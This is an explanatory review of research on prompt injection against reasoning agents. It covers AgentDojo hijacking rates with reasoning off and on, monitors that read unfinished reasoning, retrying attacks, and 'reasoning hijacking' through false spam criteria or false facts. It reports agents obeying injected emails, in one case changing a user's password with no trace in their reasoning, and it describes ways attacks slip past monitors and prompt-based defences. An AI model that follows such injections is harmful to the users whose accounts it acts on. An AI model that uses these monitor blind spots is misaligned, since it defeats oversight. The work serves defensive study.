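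### How the decision forms

To find out when the remaining variation disappears, Jia and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning partway through, made the agent continue from the cut, and sampled four continuations. If all four end the same way, the text before the cut has probably settled the matter. They call the result the determined share, D. It is the part of the variation left open at reading time that the reasoning so far has fixed. The total share decided is then

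V + (1 − V)D.

For Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks, V is 0.66, which leaves 0.34 for the reasoning to settle:

| Reasoning written | D | Calculation | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.62 | 0.87 |

(The rounded inputs give 0.847 in the third row. The published figure is 0.84, presumably from unrounded ones.)

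About a third of the variation open at reading time is settled by the time the agent has written 30 percent of its reasoning, and 13 percent of the total variation is still open at 70 percent. Jia and colleagues conclude that the decision forms gradually. The average does change gradually, but it would also do so if each run turned suddenly at a different point. The pattern also varies between models. For Qwen3-14B, D hardly moved between 30 and 50 percent of the reasoning (0.30 to 0.32), then doubled to 0.66 by 70 percent. Each of these estimates comes from only 32 to 39 mixed situations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way.

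The cuts give good evidence that the written reasoning affects what the agent does. Runs from one situation differ only in the text written since the injection arrived. When the researchers kept part of that text and let the agent continue, it reached the original outcome 73 percent of the time from a cut at 30 percent and 84 percent of the time from a cut at 70 percent.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) supports this with a more direct intervention. Qwen3-8B and a related model had to move files while the rules about which files were locked kept changing. Most of the benefit of reasoning came from what the model wrote just before each action. When the experimenters substituted reasoning written for a history that differed by one lock, the agent acted on it even though its own history contradicted it. An agent that has written a false claim into its reasoning might similarly act on that claim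 while the correct information is still in its context.

### Two requests that both seem to come from the user

Jia and colleagues suggest that reasoning leaves the outcome open for longer because the agent is weighing a conflict. AgentDojo's default attack presents the injected instruction as a message from the user, so the agent has two apparently legitimate requests from the same person. The agent has much less to weigh when an attack is openly worded as an override of earlier instructions.

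A comparison of attack templates on the banking tasks fits this account. Reasoning lowered V by 0.25 when the injection was presented as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it was explicitly presented as an override, and that smaller drop could be chance. The agent wrote about the same amount in both cases (medians of 1,145 and 1,202 tokens), so longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference. With a third template, the drop was 0.10.

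Under AgentDojo's own success rule, the drops were 0.37 for the impersonation, 0.18 for the override and 0.10 for the third template. The impersonation still has the largest effect, but the order of the other two is reversed, so the results don't support a consistent ranking of the templates from more conflict to less.

The researchers did not test their explanation causally. Models may instead have learned to recognise the override as a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist mainly by memorising known patterns, and reasoning would also change little if the response were memorised. Testing an unfamiliar injection that does not conflict with the user's request could help distinguish the two explanations.

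### Evidence that models decide earlier

Other research on reasoning models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether models refuse harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. On four models, including Qwen3-8B, the classifier's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20 percent of the reasoning.

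These findings conflict less than they appear to. The classifier compares different requests, some clearly more harmful than others, so it can score well even if the outcome of many individual runs is still undecided. The same limitation applies to Ye and colleagues' finding that internal activity before the model writes anything predicts whether an injection will succeed, because that finding comes from comparing differently worded injections.

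The numbers for partly written reasoning are also similar. Ri and colleagues measured how much continuations of the same partial reasoning disagreed, on a scale where 1 is maximum disagreement, and found values below 0.2 once a fifth of the reasoning was written. Jia and colleagues' banking result converts to about 0.21 on that scale when 30 percent of the reasoning is written (0.22 of the variance still open, times 4 × 0.38 × 0.62, where 0.38 is the attack success rate). The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the disagreement between the two groups seems to be about whether to emphasize what is already settled or what is still open.

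Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied when a model decides whether to call a tool. A classifier could predict the choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning, and this early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80 percent of the time. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the opposite choice reversed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning.

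This is good evidence that an early leaning can shape the reasoning that follows. But a request often makes clear whether it needs one of the available tools, whereas an injection that poses as the user creates real ambiguity.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found a contrast closer to that of Jia and colleagues in a task where a model decides whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, a classifier could read the decision from the prompt almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). With reasoning on, the decision was hard to read until near the end of the reasoning. So there is probably no general answer to when reasoning models decide. They may settle easy choices almost at once and hard ones only later.

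### What a monitor can learn from unfinished reasoning

If part of the decision happens in the reasoning, a monitor could read it and raise an alarm before the agent acts. Jia and colleagues gave several language models the agent's unfinished reasoning and asked each for the probability that the agent would follow the injected instruction. They also tested a lookahead monitor, which lets the agent continue several times from its current point and has a judge model examine the resulting tool calls.

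They scored each monitor only on pairs of runs from the same situation, one that complied and one that resisted. A monitor that merely recognises a dangerous email gets 0.5 on this test, since both runs contain the same email. The outcomes of the four continuations also gave an estimate of the best score anyone could get from the reasoning so far, which the researchers call the ceiling. On the banking tasks with Qwen3-8B, the scores were these:

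| Monitor | At 30% of the reasoning | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, not reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Lookahead, judged by GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The two cheaper monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek without reasoning, missed some decisions the agent had already made. They scored significantly below the ceiling in all 15 comparisons, which also covered the Slack tasks and Qwen3-14B. In 33 runs on the banking tasks, the agent was already set to comply halfway through its reasoning. Both monitors gave low scores to nine of these runs, although the reasoning in seven of the nine openly discussed the injection. In one of the seven, the agent wondered whether the attacker's account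 number was a different account or a typo. Both cheaper monitors rated this run as very safe, while all three stronger monitors flagged it.

The stronger monitors recovered most of the available information and were significantly below the ceiling in only three of 18 comparisons. But their gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.17, and with so few runs, even a fairly large gap can be statistically insignificant. The prompt may also explain part of the weaker monitors' gaps. The non-reasoning DeepSeek's gap on the banking tasks roughly halved when it had to predict the agent's next tool call before giving a probability.

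The monitors that read the reasoning also had a prompt that identified the injected instruction, information a real monitor would lack. The lookahead judge scored better even though it had to infer the instruction from the user's request and the tool result.

But the lookahead monitor had its own advantage, because it judged the same four continuations that the researchers used to estimate the ceiling. Any judge that reliably recognised an attacker's action was therefore bound to come close to that ceiling. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do this, but GPT-4o often could not tell planted tool calls from requested ones and stayed 0.17 to 0.38 below the ceiling. With one continuation instead of four, lookahead still scored 0.70 to 0.77 at 30 percent of the reasoning, so its success does not depend entirely on that overlap.

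Lookahead also takes a lot of computation, because every check runs several continuations of the agent and judges each one. Simulating more than one turn also requires a copy of the user's accounts and services, so that the simulated agent doesn't send real emails. A simpler version examines only the calls in the current turn, but it did significantly worse in three of nine comparisons, mostly on the Slack tasks, where agents often comply a few turns later. Lookahead also raised more false alarms on the Slack tasks, because some users' tasks required reading every channel, which was also the first step of the attacker's plan.

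GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly perfect at judging the calls the agent actually made, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. Checking a call at that point gives no advance warning, but it could still prevent harm if the surrounding program waits for the verdict before executing the call.

It is hard to say how early live monitoring works in practice, because the 30 percent point can't be identified until the reasoning is finished. The stronger monitors reached 0.77 to 0.78 on the Slack tasks after 256 tokens. On the banking tasks, where the median reasoning was 1,432 tokens long, they needed 1,024 tokens to pass 0.8.

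The monitor results are more tentative than the timing results. Before the experiments, Jia and colleagues wrote down four claims and the criteria for judging them. The claims about prompt layout and about reasoning lowering V held, but the two about monitors failed. They had expected the low-compute monitors to reach 0.70 by 30 percent of the reasoning, but these reached only 0.52 to 0.65. They had also expected that, in the first fifth of the reasoning, classifiers that read the agent's internal activity would beat classifiers that read text, but this happened in none of five settings. They added the stronger monitors, the cuts in the reasoning and the lookahead monitor afterwards to explain the failures. That is a reasonable way to explore a surprising result, but a new experiment should confirm the explanation before anyone relies on it.

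### Noticing an injection and hiding one

A simpler monitor that raised an alarm whenever the reasoning mentioned the injected request would often interrupt an agent that was about to do the right thing. In mixed banking situations, most of the runs that complied discussed the injection early on, but so did nearly half of the runs that resisted. Noticing an injection is different from deciding to follow it, since an agent may mention a suspicious request in order to dismiss it.

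Some decisions to follow an injection leave no trace in the agent's reasoning text. In one banking case, the injection asked the agent to change the user's account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, but it had not mentioned a password or the injected text. It then changed the password, as did all four continuations from that point. Every monitor that read the reasoning scored the run near zero, while the lookahead judges, which saw the resulting calls, rated it almost certain that something was wrong.

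This happened in other runs too. Thirty percent of the way through the reasoning, two of the stronger monitors both gave low scores to six banking runs and nine Slack runs in which the agent's compliance was already settled. In three of the banking runs and six of the Slack runs, the reasoning had not yet mentioned the injection, so a better monitor might not help much with those runs.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved growing portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. The hint had slightly influenced many steps,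 and the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30 percent less often. An injection might work the same way. If so, the reasoning about last month's bill could have been leading the agent towards the password change even though no sentence in it looked suspicious.

### Why one test run is not enough

Benchmarks usually run each combination of a user's task and an injection once. If an agent complies in a share p of runs, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82 percent when p is 0.9 and only 50 percent when p is 0.5, so mixed situations make single results unreliable. Jia and colleagues calculated how often two runs agree and how many runs it takes for a majority vote to find the more likely outcome 90 percent of the time:

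| Agent and tasks | Agreement without reasoning | Agreement with reasoning | Runs needed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, workspace | 99% | 94% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 95% | 83% | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 93% | 77% | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 95% | 68% | 11 |
| Nemotron, banking | 95% | 65% | 17 |

Nemotron with reasoning is the worst case, as a rerun gives a different result from the original 35 percent of the time. This also affects anyone who trains or tests a monitor on such results, because up to 21 percent of the labels are for outcomes the agent would not usually produce.

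An overall attack success rate is much steadier, since errors in individual cases partly cancel out. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points across the study's settings. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times and also found a fairly stable total. Small differences are still risky to report. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison based on one run per task would show an increase 14 percent of the time.

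Ordinary agent tests have the same problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they chose. Some of this variation remained even when the models always picked their most likely word. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) split the variance of a Claude Sonnet agent's scores much as V does and found that 78 percent of it came from differences between tasks. The agent completed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

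The variation also matters because an attacker can try again. In the invented case where V = 1, the agent always obeys half of the hostile emails and never obeys the rest, so sending each one 25 times would not make any more of them work. Where V = 0, nearly every email would work at least once in 25 attempts.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested repeated attacks on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long since replaced. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance, almost all the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some situations seem to have been safe however often the attacker tried.

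Reasoning could make repeated attempts more useful to an attacker. On the travel tasks, it slightly lowered the average success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B, from 49 to 44 percent, but raised the share of mixed situations, where the same injection sometimes works and sometimes fails, from 9 to 59 percent. An attacker who could send the same text several times therefore probably had more situations in which at least one attempt would succeed.

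## Does reasoning before acting make an agent harder to hijack?

Reasoning before acting could help either the user or the attacker. It gives the model a chance to notice that an instruction came from a third party, but the model also writes more text in which it could accept a false claim. Two studies from 2025 suggested that more reasoning mostly helps. In 2026 tests of agents, however, reasoning made some models much harder to hijack and others much easier.

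### The case for more reasoning

Before acting on the invoice email, a reasoning model can write down what the user asked for and who sent each message, which may make the stranger's claim look out of place.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied the inference-time compute, the amount of computation the models spent on reasoning, and did not train the models against the attacks. In one test, a model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a fixed word instead. As the models reasoned more, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. It also approached zero in a harder version with several web results, the last of which contained the injection.

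In another test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked section, which the attacker could fill with anything. One published reasoning trace shows a model considering the answer the attacker wanted, noticing that the demand for it was inside the ignored section, and rejecting it. However, attacks did not always become steadily less successful as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose before it fell. The researchers think this is because models that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions properly.

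Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to resist prompt injection. It must separate its context into parts, there must be rules about which parts to obey, it must know those rules, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last requirement. Ye and colleagues found that models often mistake a stranger's text for the user's. A model that makes this mistake could reason carefully from it and still follow the stranger's instructions.

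More reasoning also didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. In tests with requests for harmful information, an automated attacker kept finding phrasings that the models could answer without clearly breaking a rule. A user's request to do whatever the day's email requires may be similarly ambiguous.

Later in 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues found a similar benefit in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*). They set each model's reasoning length at between 100 and 16,000 tokens, making the model answer when it reached the limit and adding a word that prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Each test item had a main instruction and some data containing an unrelated instruction that the model was supposed to ignore. QwQ-32B ignored it about 35 percent of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75 percent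 with 16,000.

Wu and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to recognise and apply that rule. An agent might gain less if its developer has written no such rule. The gain may also look larger than it is, because the 35 percent comes from stopping a reasoning model after 100 tokens, before it has finished reasoning. A model designed to answer without reasoning might do better.

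### What happens when the reasoning is visible

Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning itself, counting a model as failing if its reasoning contained malicious content, regardless of its final answer. Longer reasoning consistently lowered these scores. R1-Qwen-14B's score fell from about 90 percent with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20 percent with 16,000.

They offer a simple mathematical reason to expect this. If every token has at least a probability p of being malicious, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one malicious token among L tokens is at least

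1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is one in 10,000, this comes to 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The weak point is the assumption that the risk never falls below p, because a model that dismisses an injection early may face almost no risk afterwards. The scoring rule is also harsh, since a model that repeats an injected instruction in order to reject it may count as having failed.

This result doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from seeing the model's reasoning, because no attacker in the experiment read it and used it to improve the attack. Wu and colleagues nevertheless present the result as the effect of exposing the reasoning to an attacker. Exposure is clearly dangerous if the reasoning mentions a password or another secret. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly, because participants in a public competition got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten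 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues consider exposure less worrying for prompt injection, because the attacker usually cares about what the model ends up doing.

That distinction no longer holds when a model can call tools in the middle of its reasoning, since the harm may then come before any final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100 percent of the time with a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87 percent with 8,000. This is their most relevant negative result for agents, but it is quite preliminary because the models had no real tools, and 100 tokens leave little room to make any call, safe or unsafe.

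### Misleading text in the model's own thoughts

A model might be less likely to reject a false claim once the claim is part of its own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by writing the beginning of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Some of these beginnings rambled, some contained errors, and others addressed the wrong question.

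The larger models almost always recognised that reasoning about an unrelated question was unhelpful when asked to judge it, but they often carried on with it when their own reasoning began with the same text. In the worst case, the models lost 92 percent of their original accuracy. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model (70 billion parameters). In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only checked steps within the irrelevant reasoning and didn't notice that it was working on the wrong question. A "wait" or a second check in a reasoning trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has questioned its starting point.

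Yang and colleagues then ran a jailbreak test. They put a harmful question, along with text encouraging the model to answer it, either in the user's message or in the model's reasoning about a harmless question. Among the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model, the larger ones resisted the attack better when it was in the user's message. When it was in the reasoning, the smallest model resisted best. A model's resistance to one form of the attack was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

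It is uncertain how far this applies to prompt injection, because the researchers could write directly into the model's reasoning, which the sender of an email normally can't do. They suggest that tools running during the reasoning could bring hostile text into it, but a tool result would usually still have markers showing where it came from.

More plausibly, an injection could hijack an agent by getting the model to restate the injected claim in its own words. This is a reasonable worry because agents in the file-moving experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* acted on substituted reasoning that contradicted their own history. But neither experiment measured whether an injection becomes harder to reject once the model has restated it.

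An attacker could also try to change how much the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that text designed to shorten the reasoning made o1-mini considerably easier to manipulate, though the attack worked less well on o1-preview. A monitor could at least flag unusually short reasoning.

At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. Jia and colleagues compared runs that started from the same situation and found that reasoning tended to be longer when the model obeyed the injection than when it resisted. Length alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.63. The long reasoning may have caused the failures, or a hard conflict may have caused both. Either way, a higher effort setting can make a model safer on average even though its longest runs are the riskiest.

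### The same agents with reasoning off and on

The 2025 studies mostly asked for one answer to one prompt, and their models are now old. Jia and colleagues' 2026 experiment is closer to the way people use agents. The models made tool calls in AgentDojo and continued from the same situations with reasoning off and then on. The attack success rates were these:

| Agent and tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in points |
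|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four suites | 42% | 32% | −10 |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 60% | 38% | −22 |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 78% | 67% | −11 |
| Qwen3-8B, workspace | 8% | 6% | −2 |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 49% | 44% | −5 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | −25 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | +18 |
| Nemotron, banking | 6% | 51% | +45 |

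Chance differences between reruns moved the overall rates by only a few points, so they don't explain the larger changes. The randomness settings don't explain them either. With the same settings, reasoning still cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B in the banking tasks from 59 to 38 percent.

Nemotron may have obeyed only 6 percent of the time without reasoning more because it was weak than because it was cautious, as Debenedetti and colleagues noticed with other weak models. Reasoning might have made it capable enough to carry out the injected instructions. The initial rise in the arithmetic tests on OpenAI's models may be a similar case. This explanation works less well for Gemini, which already obeyed 62 percent of the time without reasoning. The researchers did not have access to Gemini's reasoning text, so they could not check what it wrote before obeying.

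On the banking tasks, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B most against the injection that posed as a message from the user, which succeeded 60 percent of the time without reasoning and 38 percent with it. The success rates of two other attack templates fell less, from 45 to 38 percent and from 36 to 29 percent. This pattern fits the researchers' untested idea that the model weighs the user's request against the injected one as it reasons.

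The averages also hide changes in which attacks work. Jia and colleagues compared how often Qwen3-8B obeyed in each situation with reasoning on and off. The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the randomness settings changed. Part of the gap may come from having only four runs per situation with reasoning on, but reasoning seems to have made some situations safer and others more dangerous. A developer who tests an agent with reasoning off and then turns reasoning on could therefore miss attacks that work only with it on, even if the overall attack success rate falls.

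### Claude with thinking off and on

Tests of newer commercial models also give mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each with what Anthropic calls thinking switched off and on. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. A later coding test used a stronger attacker with longer and more varied training.

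These are the results without the additional classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect injections:

| Test | Model | Success per attempt, off → on | Scenarios with a success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | Opus 5 | 3.61% → 2.68% | 29 → 27 of 40 |
| Coding, first attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.15% → 0.3% | 4 → 7 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 84.94% → 90.93% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
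| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 40.30% → 19.47% | 40 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 3.57% → 0.18% | 4 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 4.86% → 2.25% | 7 → 4 of 14 |

The clearest result comes from Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, where thinking cut the attacker's success rate per attempt by about half. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Thinking would therefore help more against an attacker who can send one email than against one who can send 200.

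Some of the other differences are hard to interpret. Thinking appeared to double the first attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, but the difference was about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts. With the classifiers on, the rate was instead lower with thinking (0.09 percent) than without it (0.20 percent). The classifiers also appeared to raise the rate without thinking from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, which makes little sense for a safeguard and suggests that differences this small are noise.

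The computer-use results look stronger, but they depend on a few scenarios. All of the roughly 100 attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 without thinking came from four scenarios. Thinking also no longer helped Sonnet 5 once the classifiers were on. Attacks then succeeded 1.46 percent of the time with thinking and 1.04 percent without.

Opus 5's coding results partly measure another model, because Anthropic's safety classifiers can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which then answers it. In the first coding test, this happened to 57 percent of the requests to Opus 5 that received a valid response, and to none of Sonnet 5's. The six-point rise against the stronger attacker is therefore weak evidence that thinking makes Opus 5 itself easier to hijack.

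Comparisons in Anthropic's earlier system cards are even less useful. Gray Swan discovered that the runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking because a default setting had changed, so any differences in those cards between results labelled with and without thinking can't be effects of switching it off. Users can no longer make this comparison for Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API, because it doesn't let them disable thinking.

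### Why the results disagree

The effect of reasoning must depend partly on the model. On the same AgentDojo tasks, under the same attack, Qwen3-8B became safer with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash became more vulnerable. Whether a model is giving a single answer or acting as an agent may also matter. Wu and colleagues' simulated tool calls suggest that reasoning helps in simple, single-prompt tests and fails in agents, but the AgentDojo results don't fit that pattern.

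Differences in training may explain the mixed results. One developer might train a model to use its reasoning to check where instructions come from, while another might train it to find and complete every request in its context. Both habits could help on ordinary tasks, but under attack the first could make the model harder to hijack and the second could make it easier. This is conjecture, because none of these studies trained the same model in different ways and compared the results. The models also differ in size, general ability and how they switch between modes, and any of these differences could contribute.

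There is better evidence that the type of attack influences the size of the effect. On the banking tasks, reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B by 22 points when the injection impersonated the user, but by only 7 points with each of the other two templates. No model has yet been clearly shown to become safer against one attack and more vulnerable to another when it reasons. Sonnet 5 would be an example if the increase in its attack success rate against the first attacker were real, but that increase is probably noise.

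The wording of the developer's instructions could matter too, and it would be easier to change than training. Wu and colleagues' models had an explicit rule to reason about, and Zaremba and colleagues found the clearest benefits where the rules were unambiguous. If clear rules make reasoning useful, Gemini and Nemotron might do better if their system prompt included a rule to treat tool results only as information, but Jia and colleagues didn't test this.

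## Can an attacker change a decision without changing the task?

Clear rules may help a reasoning model resist injected commands, but an attacker can supply a false rule. The model may then do the task its user set and still reach the answer the attacker wants.

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) illustrates this with a spam filter. In goal hijacking, text in an email tells the filter to abandon its task or to output a particular verdict. In reasoning hijacking, the email contains a false criterion, such as a claim that only emails with active links now count as spam. A spam email without links then gets through. The filter still judges whether the email is spam, as the user asked, but it applies the sender's definition of spam.

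Many defences look for instructions to do something else, or for behaviour that departs from the user's request. A false criterion for spam may trigger neither kind of check, because it seems relevant to the task and the filter's output looks normal. The user would have to read the email to notice the mistake.

### Three tasks and five models

Liu and colleagues define reasoning hijacking as an attack that changes the model's verdict without changing the task instruction or injecting text that directly orders a verdict or a new task. They tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on spam emails, toxic Wikipedia comments and negative film reviews.

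Their attack success rate covers only the items that a model classifies correctly without an attack. If a filter classifies 900 of 1,000 emails correctly and the attack changes its decision on 810 of them, the rate is 90 percent. The rate excludes the model's ordinary mistakes, but it counts legitimate emails that the attack causes the filter to mark as spam, which their senders would rarely want.

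The table gives success rates for spam detection under three defences that only change the prompt. One warns the model about malicious instructions, one tells it not to obey commands in the data, and one repeats the task after the email. The combined attack and the topic attack are both forms of goal hijacking.

| Model and attack | No defence | Warning | Reminder | Repeated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
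| Qwen3-4B, combined attack | 100% | 64.2% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, topic attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, criteria attack | 92.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, combined attack | 100% | 67.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B, topic attack | 93.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 94.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, criteria attack | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, the warning cut the combined attack's success by more than a third but barely affected the criteria attack. This fits the claim that such defences miss false criteria. However, the topic attack succeeded every time under every prompt-based defence, on all three tasks. These defences therefore also failed to stop some goal hijacking, so they may have failed against the criteria attack for reasons unrelated to the task staying intact. The Gemma-3-27B results support the claim better. On film reviews, the warning cut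 the topic attack's success rate from 99.9 to 45.6 percent, while the criteria attack's stayed at about 94 percent.

The full criteria attack also contains a made-up justification that ends in the wrong verdict, which comes close to the direct order that the definition excludes. Without the justification, the success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 92.7 to 59.2 percent on spam and from 78.2 to 35.3 percent on film reviews. The lower figures are probably a better estimate of how well a false criterion works by itself.

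### Defences that train the model

Liu and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train models to follow the trusted instruction and ignore commands in the data. Under StruQ, the criteria attack succeeded 47 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the task, and beat every goal-hijacking attack on all three tasks. Under SecAlign, it succeeded 15 to 55 percent of the time, and the topic attack did better on spam (84.8 percent against 55.3) and about equally well on toxic comments. There is therefore good evidence that StruQ is weaker against the criteria attack than against goal hijacking, but the evidence for SecAlign is mixed. The comparison doesn't include the same models without these defences, so it can't show how much either one helped.

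There is stronger evidence that the criteria attack leaves the task in place. The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B extra instructions, such as answering in a particular data format. The model followed the format instruction 98 percent of the time under the criteria attack and at most 49 percent of the time under any goal-hijacking attack.

Reasoning hijacking can still be detected by measuring a model's attention to its original instruction. Attacked inputs lowered this attention even though the model was still doing the right task, but the difference from clean inputs was smaller than with goal hijacking.

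### From labels to actions

A spam filter only attaches a label, whereas an agent can look things up before it acts. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 cases in a simulated company, a software project and an online marketplace. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record shows an authorised refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise it to $1,074.99.

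Within each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied what the planted text was about. The text could demand the larger refund outright, cite a false policy, or misstate what the record means, for example. These are average success rates across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, with no defence and with a defence that detects and removes injected text:

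| What the planted text is about | No defence | With detection and removal |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The actions available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of something observed | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6% | 12.1% |

False rules worked best when there was no defence, so the basic finding extends to actions. But they beat plain demands by only about six percentage points, and their success rate of 21 percent was far below the more than 90 percent seen in the spam tests. One likely reason is that every request named the source that should decide the matter. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted an attack, they cited that source about 99 percent of the time. Agents might do worse with everyday requests, which seldom name such a source.

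Removing suspicious text worked fairly well against false rules but much less well against false statements of fact. A rule still sounds somewhat like an instruction, while a wrong total looks like the data the agent needs to read. The spam filter's false criterion may therefore be easier to catch than a false fact about the email.

An attack can also benefit from seeking a result that resembles the right answer, even if the injected text is an ordinary command. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a workshop announcement that is correct except for the starting time. They compared attacks of this kind with attacks that sought a fixed, unrelated result, allowing three attempts per task. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed on 3.2 percent of language tasks when the target was unrelated and 36.7 percent when it was subtly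 incorrect. All seven models failed more often with subtly incorrect targets. The model that wrote the attacks saw the user's request and a correct answer, which an ordinary sender would not have.

### A component that can only choose

A developer might try to avoid these problems by using a component that cannot write free text, such as Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and it returns a typed decision, which consists of one chosen option and a probability for every option. Jev can't invent a dangerous action, but it can choose one that is on the list.

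*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) turned 510 cases from an existing agent benchmark into such choices. The three options in the main test were usually to finish the user's task, call the previous tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted. Injected text raised the probability of the attacker's option by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose it in only nine cases (1.8 percent). When the injected text also told Jev to ignore its previous instructions, the attack was weaker and never succeeded.

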